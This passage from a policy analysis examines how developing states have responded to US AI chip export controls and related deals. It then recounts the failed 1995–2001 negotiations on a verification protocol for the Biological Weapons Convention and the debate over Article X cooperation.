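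The ceiling had several exceptions. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without an individual licence, so a university that wanted 290 chips would not have needed one. American cloud companies that met security standards could build data centres in middle-tier countries, but each could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing in any one of them. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for trusted status, which allowed it up to 320,000 chips over two years in exchange for similar safeguards. The hypothetical Ghanaian company with its 20,000 chips would have needed a licence or trusted status. Under an ordinary licence, it would have used two-fifths of Ghana's allowance.

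Some of the loudest complaints came from rich countries and from chip sellers. Nvidia called the rule government overreach. The European Commission objected that it treated members of the EU's single market differently, and Poland protested at being placed in the middle tier. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule too. A developing country's memories of being denied technology can't explain Poland's protest, and governments of all kinds dislike being ranked by others.

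The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason supports the first premise, though Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered more than diplomats' objections. Because of the withdrawal, no middle-tier government ever had to choose between 50,000 chips without an agreement and 100,000 chips with one, so the rule can't settle the second premise.

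The chip controls continued after the United States withdrew the tiers. Cai and Guan count them among the American policies that have survived changes of president, and argue that they affect most developing countries indirectly, through cloud companies and supply chains, rather than through any treaty. Since May 2025, the United States has set the conditions separately for each deal.

### Conditions that importers have accepted

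The Gulf states have accepted the most conditions. In April 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion US dollars in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, under an agreement with security assurances that the US and UAE governments had helped to shape. G42 had already begun to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI data centre campus. The UAE committed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

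In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met what the department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A GB300 is much faster than an H100, so either company could have enough computing power to approach a 10^26 FLOP threshold. The announcement did not specify what the companies had to report or how often.

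A year earlier, Saudi Arabia had voted for the UN paragraph condemning export restrictions, but that vote was a poor predictor of how it would respond to an offer of chips.

Malaysia, an even clearer case, also voted for the paragraph and has become one of Asia's busiest places to build data centres, especially in the southern state of Johor. American officials suspected that some of the chips sent there were going on to China. In March 2025 the Malaysian trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit, and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand if the chips were not on the national list of controlled goods.

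Malaysia thus used its own law and officials to help enforce another country's export policy, which is one of the duties a compute treaty might impose. But the rule is much narrower than compute verification because it applies only when chips leave or pass through Malaysia. It does not require the owner of a data centre in Johor to report what he trains on chips that stay there, or to admit foreign inspectors.

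Several developing states have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE signed its declaration in January 2026, and India signed in February during the New Delhi summit. The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections. India and the UAE both belong to BRICS, but they are still working with Washington on the same supply chain that the other members complain about.

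Chips that report their own location would be a more direct test, because importers would have an American monitoring device inside their own data centres. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips. Nvidia has developed similar software that customers can choose to install. A legal requirement would still provide little evidence of consent, because importers would have no vote on it and could agree only by buying the chips.

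China has reacted to such ideas as the second premise predicts. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors" or "kill switches". The regulator's suspicion may have been partly a pretext, since the Chinese government also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But a government that already believes the United States wants to hold it back has good reason to see an American location check as part of the same policy. China might view a check under joint control differently, but nobody has yet offered it one.

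China and Malaysia have reacted differently to chip export controls, which makes it hard to generalise about developing states. China is trying to do without American chips, so it loses little by objecting to the conditions on their export, while Malaysia's data centre industry depends on those chips.

### Why their interests differ

Cai and Guan sort developing countries into four groups by what they can do in AI and what they want from its governance. Most members of the African Union put development first. The countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) try to balance rules made by others. India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia want to shape rules of their own. Pacific and Caribbean island states work mainly through regional and international organisations. Cai and Guan work at a Chinese university and describe China's approach more warmly than its rivals', but this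 classification does not favour China. They conclude that these countries are unlikely to form a united "third pole" in AI soon.

For a compute agreement, it makes sense to group states slightly differently, separating the UAE and Saudi Arabia from India and Brazil. The Gulf states have the money, energy and land to host data centres, and they get chips in very large numbers because Washington trusts them enough to sell to them. That trust is worth more when other countries don't have it. A treaty that gave every party the same presumption of access would reduce their advantage, and a limit on large training runs would make the campuses they are building less valuable. But the treaty could also protect them if a future American president reconsidered their licences. Malaysia is in a similar position, with less money and fewer political assurances.

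India, Brazil and Indonesia have large home markets and want AI industries of their own. They have fewer chips than they want but can expect many more, so they have to judge a threshold by how many they hope to have in ten years. They also care a great deal about who writes the rules. India has refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1960s, on the grounds that it permanently divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. India would raise the same objection to an agreement that let the United States and China change everyone else's obligations, even if it affected few Indian data centres at first.

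States with almost no chips have the least to lose from a high threshold. Cai and Guan put the number of data centres in Africa at about 260, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. These counts include data centres of every kind and don't account for size. The same source lists only about 369 in China, which plainly has far more computing than that suggests. A better indication of the gap is that only about 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet. The report argues that governments in that position worry less about catastrophe from frontier models than about crop warnings, public health and schools. They could reasonably object to having their few technical officials spend time on a register of machines the country doesn't have.

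That is a reason to expect indifference rather than refusal. Cai and Guan write that it is not difficult to get developing countries to sign. They think it is harder to give those countries the means to evaluate models, regulate what they buy and get access to computing. If they are right, the refusal argument fails for this group, but many of these states might sign and then do very little, much as many parties to the biological weapons treaty never file the yearly reports they promised. Under a low threshold, nobody would then be searching for the small clusters in those states.

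Cai and Guan point out that poorer states have the most say in the General Assembly, which can only recommend, and the least in export control groups and technical standards bodies, whose decisions affect what a country can buy. So it is natural for these states to bring their complaints about chips to the General Assembly and then negotiate quietly with the US government. This also explains why their votes and contracts can conflict without anyone being insincere.

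Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), three researchers with ties to the African research programme ILINA, made an early case for why developing states should matter to people worried about AI catastrophe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, they argued that specialists had focused almost entirely on the United States, China and Europe, and had wrongly assumed that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could play only a marginal part. Three of their four claims were technical: some of these countries might host the supercomputers or data centres on which developers train dangerous models, some supply workers who rate a model's answers so that developers can improve it, and some have engineers who could make a freely released model more dangerous.

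The claim about data centres has held up best, since any rule on training compute now has to account for the data centres in Abu Dhabi and Johor. The claim about freely released models points to a gap in any such rule, because someone who adapts an existing model needs far less compute than its original developer did and could stay below almost any threshold.

The fourth claim Abungu and colleagues made was that developing countries had changed earlier international rules partly by making a persuasive argument about what was at stake. In the climate talks, these countries argued that cutting carbon would hold back growth, and in the dispute over drug patents, they argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues asked what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. They acknowledged that they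 were reasoning mostly by analogy, and neither case involved inspectors. But the argument that AI is essential to development is now common in UN debates, and a proposal to restrict large training runs would have to contend with it.

### What the chip deals can and cannot show about a treaty

No developing government appears to have taken a public position on a treaty to verify or license compute. The UN resolutions and coalition statements cover access, capacity-building and the role of the United Nations, but not compute thresholds or data centre inspections.

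Among developing states, China has come closest to taking a position on compute verification or licensing. At the Security Council in September 2026, its representative called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative opposed global governance and any transfer of responsibility to international organisations (CNews). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposition to global governance served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological lead through monopoly. These statements support international rules in general but don't commit China to letting anyone count its chips. The silence of other developing states is not surprising. The draft proposals come from research groups, and no government with a large share of the world's chips has put one forward, so an Indian or Indonesian minister gains nothing by responding to them.

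The chip deals therefore have to serve as indirect evidence, and they count against the simplest form of the second premise. Some developing states don't regard every form of monitoring as an insult, since they have accepted foreign security conditions and reporting on chips in their own territory, and one of them has written a permit rule to reassure Washington.

G42 and Humain accepted conditions in return for permission to buy tens of thousands of the best chips in the world. This does not show that their governments would sign a treaty with similar terms, mainly because there is no reason to think that either company or either government would have accepted the conditions without the chips. A treaty might provide no chips, or only a promise of access that depended on a supplier's goodwill. Some proposals try to write the exchange into the treaty itself, and their chances depend heavily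 on how firm the promise of chips is.

The conditions also cover less than a verification system would. Judging by the public announcements, they are meant to prevent chips from being diverted or used by unauthorised people. They do not limit how large a model the buyer may train for itself. They apply to a company's American chips, whereas verification would have to cover every large cluster in the country, including any the army had bought elsewhere. A Gulf government can therefore accept a good deal of reporting on a commercial data centre without revealing anything about its intelligence service.

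The UAE reports to the United States, which it also relies on for its defence. Under a treaty, the information might instead go to an international body with Chinese, Iranian or Israeli staff. Some governments would prefer that to dealing with Washington alone, because an international body would at least have to treat them like everyone else, but others would find it much worse. None of the deals involved a neutral inspector, so they can't show which governments would prefer one.

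The sample is also skewed, because Washington negotiated with countries that had money, energy or a good location, and was most willing to sell to those it already trusted. Ghana and Bolivia received no comparable offer, so nobody knows how they would have responded. A government can also leave a chip deal fairly easily, by letting the contract run out and buying elsewhere if it can find a seller, while leaving a treaty on the terms of the MIRI draft would be much harder.

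The same caution applies to governments that have protested. A government that votes against export controls it had no say in might still accept inspections that it helped design and that apply equally to the United States. Better evidence would come from negotiations in which developing states helped write the rules and had to decide whether to admit international inspectors to their own laboratories and factories.

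## The failed attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

Between 1995 and 2001, about 55 parties to the BWC met in Geneva to negotiate a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have added compulsory declarations and inspections to the 1972 ban. Some developing states were among the most active drafters. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) counts more than 450 working papers, including 78 from South Africa and 16 from the United States. The talks ended without a protocol. Close observers disagree about whether the United States wrecked an achievable treaty or abandoned one that would have failed anyway.

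### Why the 1972 treaty had no inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. Tucker explains in *Biological Weapons Breakdown* that the two governments reworked a 1969 British draft between themselves, then presented it to the other negotiating states as finished. They removed the formal verification provisions and made the UN Security Council solely responsible for investigating breaches. Both had a veto there, so either could block an inquiry into itself or an ally. An early UN document, quoted in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), records that negotiators had always understood that verification would be national rather than international.

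National verification meant that each party watched the others with whatever intelligence it had. A party that suspected another of a violation could consult it under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Neither article gave it a right to inspect a laboratory, and a country without satellites or spies would seldom have had enough evidence to make a complaint. Later conferences added the yearly reports, which most parties did not file regularly, and a voluntary procedure for discussing allegations.

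Soviet violations showed how weak these provisions were. In 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a secret Soviet weapons facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Defectors later confirmed that the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive work in Sverdlovsk. Throughout those years, the Soviet government could have vetoed any Security Council investigation.

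Iraq's biological weapons programme became international news during the 1991 Gulf War. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the war drew attention to the BWC's lack of verification. The war also sped up talks on a chemical weapons treaty with a detailed inspection system, and some governments saw a chance to create a similar system for biological weapons.

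### From an expert study to a mandate

When the parties met to review the BWC in 1991, several governments wanted to start negotiating verification. The George H. W. Bush administration refused. It argued that lawful and unlawful work look too much alike in dual-use facilities, that states would not agree to inspections intrusive enough to find a hidden programme, and that foreign inspectors would spy on American laboratories and companies. Under pressure from its European allies, it agreed to have government experts study whether verification was technically feasible, without negotiating anything.

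The expert group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some, such as reading scientific journals, collecting trade statistics and studying satellite images, could be done from a distance, while others involved visits. The experts concluded in September 1993 that combinations of the measures would strengthen the treaty, though they admitted that some of the technology had shortcomings. Tucker stresses that they wrote "would" and not "might". Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, calls their results vague and inconclusive. Both readings seem fair, because the experts thought that inspections would help but did not settle how much.

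Kenneth Ward was deputy head of the US delegation to the protocol talks from 1995 until February 2001. He writes that the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verifying the ban, but believed that more openness could still deter violations. That change of policy made negotiations possible. In September 1994, a special conference of the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to write a legally binding instrument. The parties decided by consensus, so the group's mandate had to include what each bloc wanted:

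- measures to promote compliance, which were the Western Group's main aim;
- confidence-building measures, which would build on the existing voluntary declarations and were closely related to the Western aim;
- definitions of terms and "objective criteria", which Russia demanded in return for supporting negotiations at all;
- measures to put Article X into effect, on which the NAM insisted.

Ward thinks the last two doomed the talks. He suspects Russia wanted definitions to protect an illegal weapons programme. The BWC judges possession by its purpose, so no quantity is automatically lawful. Russia proposed a limit for each pathogen below which a laboratory would not be presumed in violation, and a weapons laboratory could have stayed below it. Zelicoff, who had been a US delegate from 1991 to 1999, argued in *An Impractical Protocol* that such limits also make little technical sense, because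 a small sample can quickly grow into a large one.

Western governments disliked some of the mandate's demands but accepted it, hoping to deal with those demands later. According to Tucker, the United States insisted that negotiators avoid the word "verification", because it didn't think the protocol could prove that anyone was complying. Yet Pearson and colleagues quote the American diplomat Donald Mahley telling the 1994 conference that declarations and visits could provide a solid foundation for "the verification regime". Seven years later, Mahley announced that the United States rejected the protocol.

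### Six years of drafting

The Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", a shared draft in which delegates put square brackets around any wording they disputed. The last version had more than a thousand pairs of brackets.

Western governments could not agree on how much inspection they wanted. The European Union wanted a system close to the CWC's, with broad declarations, random inspections to check them and a large organisation. Some US agencies agreed, while others wanted a small protocol with few declarations and a strong procedure for investigating specific suspicions. Ward writes that the agencies fought over this until 2000 and that the United States was too divided to lead.

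Several governments outside the Western Group wanted to make investigations harder to start. Russia at first proposed that only the Security Council could authorise one, which would have preserved its veto. It also opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks of disease like the one in Sverdlovsk. China later took the same position. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultations before any investigation, and Pakistan also wanted a right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security.

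But the same four Asian states favored oversight of exports, and wanted an international body to have more power over national export decisions than the Western states would accept.

### The demand for a say over exports

Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the NAM's campaign on suppliers' export controls, which they regarded as arbitrary and a breach of Article X. Their proposal had three parts. Suppose, for example, that a vaccine company in Pakistan ordered a fermenter from a German manufacturer.

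Germany would have had to grant an export licence if Pakistan gave an end-user assurance, a promise that the fermenter would be used only for purposes the treaty allows. If Germany doubted the promise, it would have had to consult Pakistan. If they still disagreed, Pakistan could have asked for a denial review, in which a panel of independent experts would make a binding decision, by majority vote, on whether Germany was entitled to refuse. All parties to the protocol would also have had to "invalidate" existing discriminatory export control regimes, which meant ending the Australia Group.

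This would have given importers the neutral review that the BWC lacks. Suppliers would have had to defend their export refusals before people they did not control.

Western governments objected most strongly to the binding review. Ward explains that in a case like this one, Germany would have had to show that Pakistan was doing prohibited work. Its evidence would often be secret intelligence, and showing it to the panel could expose the source. The panel might also ask why Germany had not requested an inspection. If inspectors had already visited and found nothing conclusive, Pakistan would say they had cleared it. Germany would then have had to choose between sending equipment to a country it suspected and revealing the source of its suspicions.

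Rissanen (2001) reports in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that Italy put the objection differently in May 2001, asking whether the sponsors would let an international body overturn their own export refusals in a case that threatened their security. Italy also pointed out that exporters profit greatly from these sales and have little reason to refuse honest customers. The question was fair, since India and China were themselves becoming exporters of sensitive technology. The point about profits is weaker, because when a government refuses a licence, it is the company that loses the sale.

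Ward believes that Iran wanted restricted equipment for a weapons programme and that China may have had the same aim. All four states were actual or aspiring nuclear powers, and he thinks they probably hoped that weaker controls on biology would lead to weaker controls on nuclear goods. He presents these motives as likely rather than proven. The US government publicly suspected Iran and China of breaking the BWC at the time, but a government that only wanted vaccines and better crops could have made the same demands. India explained its position in those terms in July 2001. *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (Sood, 2001) said that biotechnology had become vital to food and health, so developing countries needed to be certain of getting it if they joined.

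The demands had softened somewhat in tone by then. In May 2001, China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Mexico, Pakistan and Sri Lanka submitted a joint paper that accepted each state's right to use discretion in its export decisions. They still wanted guidelines negotiated by all parties and a way to settle disputes. China's ambassador said that his government did not oppose national export controls as such, but still wanted to abolish "discriminatory" arrangements between suppliers. Mexico's and India's dislike of the Australia Group did not last once they could join it.

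### Help for laboratories in place of inspections

Another NAM proposal would have let requests for help use up the time set aside for inspections. The draft protocol provided for two kinds of routine visit. In a transparency visit, inspectors would go to a randomly chosen declared facility and check whether its declaration was plausible. In an assistance visit, experts would go to any facility that invited them, declared or not, and advise on matters such as laboratory safety, training and good manufacturing practice.

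In 1999 the NAM proposed that if requests for assistance exceeded the number planned for the year, the organisation should cut its random transparency visits to make room. For example, if it had the staff for 100 visits, it might plan 70 random visits and 30 assistance visits. If governments then asked for 60 assistance visits, it would make only 40 random visits, and if they asked for 100, it would make none.

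Ward thought this showed that many NAM delegations did not care about biological weapons. They kept the proposal in the rolling text, in brackets, until the end. A more sympathetic explanation is that a health ministry with a few poorly equipped laboratories would gain more from a week of expert advice than from a random visit to a vaccine plant in Belgium. Most declared facilities were in rich countries, so most of the cancelled visits would have been there too. But even if its sponsors meant well, the proposal was seriously flawed, because any group of governments could have stopped random visits everywhere, including in their own countries, by asking for enough help.

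### What the chair's compromise contained

By early 2001 the group had less than a year to finish before the next review conference, and negotiating the disputed passages one by one was not producing agreement. On 30 March the chair, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued his own draft, known as the composite text, which was 210 pages long according to the Arms Control Association. Tóth kept what delegates had agreed and filled in the rest with compromises that he said should leave them all unhappy.

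The system began with declarations. Each party would summarise any offensive weapons programme it had run between 1946 and the date it joined the BWC. It would then report every year on its biodefence work, its high-security laboratories and certain production plants, and on laboratories that worked with listed microbes and toxins.

The rules for biodefence were less strict for large programmes. In general, a party had to declare a biodefence laboratory only if it had more than 15 staff or did a comparable amount of work. If the party had no laboratory that large, the cut-off fell to two staff. Tóth wanted to ensure that small programmes did not escape declaration altogether, but a country with many large laboratories could leave its small ones out. India called such exemptions "carve outs" for the benefit of some countries and asked for their removal.

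After the declarations came visits and investigations. An Executive Council of 51 member states would take the main decisions.

| Type of check | What would start it | What could stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency visit | Random selection of a declared facility | The host decides how much inspectors see inside |
| Clarification visit | Another party's doubts about a declaration | Unless the host offers a visit, two-thirds of the Council must vote for it |
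| Investigation of an alleged attack on the requesting state's own territory | A request from that state | Three-quarters of the Council must vote to stop it |
| Investigation of a suspect facility | A request from another party | A majority of the Council must vote for it |

Before a clarification visit, the suspected party would have had 30 days to reply in writing, and the two sides would then have held a meeting. If doubts remained, the head of the organisation could have suggested that the suspected party offer a visit. The matter would have gone to the Council only if the party made no offer within 21 days. When the question was whether a party had left a facility out of its declaration, China and Iran wanted to rely on consultation, while the EU thought compulsory visits were essential. Tóth designed the long procedure to try to satisfy both positions.

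On exports, he said he was offering a partial deal or none. Parties would have to regulate transfers of dangerous agents and of equipment such as large fermenters, and make sure the buyers' purposes were peaceful. They would report totals for some kinds of export and could consult one another about how the rules were working. But there would be no binding review of refusals to export, and the Australia Group would survive. The EU still objected to the consultations because they might lead to pressure on national decisions.

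The NAM was divided over Tóth's composite text. Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcomed it on the first day of the April session, although it offered developing states much less on exports than the NAM had asked for. China, Iran, Pakistan and Libya criticised it. On 4 May, those four, along with Cuba, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, called for the group to go straight back to the rolling text. By the end of the session, however, about forty countries had expressed support for the composite text, and some of the critics had begun to suggest changes to it.

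### The American rejection and the replies

The last session opened on 23 July 2001. Rissanen followed it for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, and reports in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001) that some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, were now ready to work from the composite text. Brazil spoke for 35 of them, from several regional groups. Iran said it was ready to discuss the text, and India wanted only limited adjustments.

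On 25 July, Mahley told the group that the United States could not accept the composite text and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. The State Department's International Information Programs published his full statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001).

Mahley's main argument was that inspectors would be very unlikely to catch a violator. Only a limited number of recognisable plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so inspectors can list them all and visit them regularly. But the United States alone, Mahley said, had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of sites with some relevance to the BWC, and their number and locations kept changing. States would declare only a sample of these sites, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of those declared. Most visits would be to the countries least likely to have a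 weapons programme.

Mahley also argued that the visits could do harm. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and he thought that declarations detailed enough to be useful would expose its secrets. A company's production capacity could reveal its market, and its plant layout could reveal how it kept costs down. If the company hid this information from inspectors, as the protocol allowed, other countries might accuse it of hiding a weapon. Mahley also refused to give up export controls in exchange for inspections. He said that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty", and that the United States would keep the Australia Group's export controls.

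American officials had some evidence for their view of inspections. Between 1994 and 1996, they carried out mock inspections at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites. Zelicoff reports that routine visits left inspectors less confident that a lawful facility was obeying the treaty. Vaccine production looked much like weapons production. Laboratories rarely kept central records of their microbes, so honest declarations contained errors that looked suspicious. Only investigations of an alleged attack gave clear answers. Zelicoff concedes that the exercises were far from exhaustive. A member of the National Security Council staff also kept the results from other governments until late in the talks.

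Iraq was the other main piece of evidence. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors could go anywhere in the country without notice, yet their directors regretted that they had not uncovered the full extent of its biological programme. This is a strong argument against expecting much from a few less intrusive visits, but a weaker one against declarations. Revill and colleagues point out that understanding global trade was critical to the inspectors' biological work in Iraq, so records of who had bought what equipment might have been useful elsewhere too.

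Critics of the US position thought the harm from visits was greatly exaggerated. Tucker notes that the United States would have received at most seven visits a year and could have controlled what inspectors saw. He adds that it had asked for some of the weaknesses it later complained about, and that it had kept the word "verification" out of the talks, then condemned the protocol for not verifying anything. Pearson and colleagues argue that the protocol should be compared with the existing BWC, which had no visits and no compulsory declarations.

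These replies address the risk to secrets better than the doubts about detection. Seven visits a year on the host's terms would put few secrets at risk, but those same limits mean the visits would find few weapons. The stronger case for the protocol was that it could make cheating harder, though not impossible.

Brazil and Australia made that case the next day. Brazil said that no treaty could be completely foolproof and that agreements between all states had a legitimacy that other measures lacked. It also rejected any disarmament treaty based "solely on verification", because developing countries needed cooperation in return. Australia agreed that absolute verification was impossible, but said the protocol would make cheating harder and protect secrets well enough. It warned, however, that the American decision was not the only problem, since other delegations still disagreed on important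 points and some had never seemed in a hurry to finish.

### Why nobody went ahead without the United States

Other countries could have tried to conclude the protocol without the United States. Under Tóth's draft, it would have entered into force after 65 ratifications spread across the world's regions, and US ratification was not required. Diplomats discussed the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which other governments were still pursuing after the United States had rejected it.

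Within about two weeks, the other states had decided not to continue without the United States. Rissanen gives two reasons, which she heard mostly in private conversations. First, the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so an agreement without it would leave out many of the most important laboratories. Second, China, Russia and others were unlikely to accept inspections if the United States did not, so the protocol's supporters would be left inspecting only one another. Iran said publicly that the protocol needed to include every country with an advanced biotechnology industry. On 3 August, Tóth found broad support for his text, but also a feeling that continuing without the United States might do more harm than good.

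The group could not agree on a report of its failure. Cuba and Iran wanted to name the United States, which refused to allow it. Chile, Mexico and Brazil suggested the words "one delegation", but Western delegations would accept only Tóth's wording. He then proposed a one-paragraph report recording that the group had not fulfilled its mandate and that the mandate remained in force. The Western Group would accept this, but some NAM states thought it was too little. The session broke up in the early hours of 18 August without a report. In November 2002 the parties settled for yearly meetings about voluntary national measures, and the Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001.

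### Who was to blame

Ward argues that the talks would have failed whatever the United States had done. Iran had said there would be no protocol unless the group resolved the dispute over exports. Russia was dissatisfied with the definitions, and both Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. The group decided by consensus, so any of these governments could block a protocol. In Ward's view, the Western states would eventually have had to choose between a protocol that damaged the BWC and no protocol, and the American announcement gave others a convenient scapegoat.

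Ward and Rissanen disagree mainly about what the events meant. Both report the call of 4 May to return to the rolling text, for example, but Ward thought it showed that Tóth's attempt to end the deadlock had failed. Rissanen, writing at the time, noted that India and Mexico had not signed the call and that some signatories were commenting on Tóth's draft within days. Ward does not mention this change or the statements of 23 to 25 July. He had left his post with the delegation in February, before the composite text appeared, and was defending a decision by the government he had served. This does not make him wrong about the demands, which he documents from the negotiators' own papers.

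The count of fifty countries is not conclusive either. Rissanen reports that some delegates suspected others of hurrying to endorse the text to score "cheap points", because they expected the United States to reject it. The American press had been predicting a rejection since April. If Iran expected one too, it could offer to discuss the text without risk of having to accept inspections. Countries could also agree to negotiate from a draft without agreeing to its contents. In the same week, according to Mahley, an unnamed delegation was still demanding that states dissolve all separate export control regimes once the protocol took effect.

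The suspicion is much less convincing for Brazil, Chile and South Africa. They had backed the text in April, when the American decision was still a rumour, even though this meant openly disagreeing with China and Iran. They also had to accept a draft that gave them neither a binding review of export denials nor an end to the Australia Group.

Jez Littlewood, who worked for the UN secretariat of the talks from 1998, takes a position between Ward and the protocol's defenders. In the history that Tucker reviews, he calls the United States the principal cause of the failure but says the draft needed more than American approval. Twenty-eight states had asked for 87 changes, some of them contradictory. He thinks China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia did not want intrusive inspections and were privately glad of the American decision. Revill and colleagues, two of whom were diplomats at the talks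 for Australia and New Zealand, also judge that the group was some way from agreeing on a robust system.

The protocol was probably not about to succeed in August 2001, but Ward's claim that it was bound to fail goes too far. He acknowledges that China and the more radical NAM states had also challenged the chairs' drafts in the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks. They won some concessions, but most of each draft survived. The consensus rule did not have to block the protocol either. When India blocked the test ban treaty in Geneva in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Tucker believes that the protocol's opponents could not have stopped it outright if the United States had given it determined support. The United States never did, so Iran and India never had to decide whether to accept inspections without the export terms they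 wanted.

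## Peaceful cooperation as the price of biological verification

In the 1990s, Iran, India, Pakistan and China based their export demands on Article X of the BWC. The parties to the convention still disagree about what the article requires. Since 2023 they have resumed negotiating over it in Geneva, alongside verification, and the question of what importers should get in return for accepting inspections has come up again.

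### What Article X asks for

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes both paragraphs of Article X at length. Paragraph 1 requires parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Those "in a position to do so" must also help to develop and apply discoveries, for example to prevent disease. Paragraph 2 requires parties to carry out the rest of the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. A government could break paragraph 1 by doing nothing, but it can break paragraph 2 only by taking some action, such as blocking a sale without good reason.

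Many NAM governments therefore read Article X as a promise of active assistance. On this reading, if a poor country needs a disease laboratory and a rich one could help build it, the rich one has a duty to help. Western governments more often treat the article as a limit on how the treaty is applied. In their view, the BWC is a disarmament treaty, its parties must not use it to obstruct lawful biology, and each party decides how much help to give. The wording gives some support to both sides. "Shall also cooperate" requires more than restraint, but "in a position to do so" lets each party judge how much it can give.

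The drafting history slightly favours the Western reading. The clause first appeared in 1971, in a draft from the Soviet Union and its allies that closely followed the new nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-aligned states added the duty to cooperate in developing and applying discoveries, apparently without much opposition, and for some years nobody paid the article much attention. But from 1986 onwards the parties' review conferences, held roughly every five years, agreed on longer and longer lists of measures under Article X, including training, disease surveillance and vaccine production. Repeatedly accepting those lists makes it harder for a government to call assistance an afterthought now.

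Nobody has settled how much assistance would be enough. If parties had to meet every request, one unmet request would put them all in breach, but if any help counted, a rich state could comply by holding a single workshop. Each party judges its own performance, so donors point to the many projects they fund, and recipients point to their unmet requests.

### The pull of Article III

Suppose a public laboratory in Senegal orders a freeze-dryer from a company in France. The machine turns a bacterial culture into a stable powder, which is useful for storing vaccines and also for making a weapon. The French government has to judge what the laboratory will do with the machine in order to reconcile Article X with Article III's ban on helping anyone acquire biological weapons. A wrong refusal mostly hurts Senegal, but a wrong approval may lead to deaths for which France will be blamed. A cautious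 official therefore has good reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and Senegal can't check whether the doubt was genuine.

Six of the review conferences noted that parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. Three of them, the Sixth, Seventh and Eighth, also called for "effective national export controls" to make sure that every transfer has a permitted purpose. These statements are consistent as long as states agree on which buyers are peaceful. If they disagree, an exporter can cite the call for export controls to refuse a transfer, and the importer can cite the statement on Article III to object.

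Cooperation can also attract suspicion. In 2022 Russia accused US-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine of violating the BWC, and made the first complaint to the Security Council in the treaty's history. Ukraine and the United States replied that the work was ordinary public health, which they had documented publicly for years. Several parties warned that such accusations could deter governments from joint projects. Visits from a trusted inspectorate might have protected the laboratories, so verification could help states that want more assistance.

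### What officials and experts told interviewers

Public statements in Geneva tend to come from the most determined governments. To find out what others thought, researchers at Johns Hopkins University held 35 interviews with 48 people from 26 countries between June 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-nine worked on or with delegations to the BWC, nine worked for international organisations and ten were independent experts. The researchers promised not to name anyone, then sorted the answers by theme.

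Several delegations, particularly from the NAM and poorer countries, said development was a core part of the treaty. One participant called the treaty a "grand bargain" in which states give up biological weapons for good and get access to biology for peaceful uses. Others, more often from richer countries, said the BWC was mainly about disarmament and its limited money should go to countering deliberate threats. The division was not strict, and people on both sides agreed that parties could always do more to help one another.

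The treaty's assistance database shows a mismatch between the help governments request and the help others offer. The parties created it in 2011 to connect governments that need help with those offering it. It held 76 requests and 30 offers. Requests tended to be for laboratory capacity, materials and technology, while offers tended to be for help with preventing proliferation and writing national laws to carry out the treaty.

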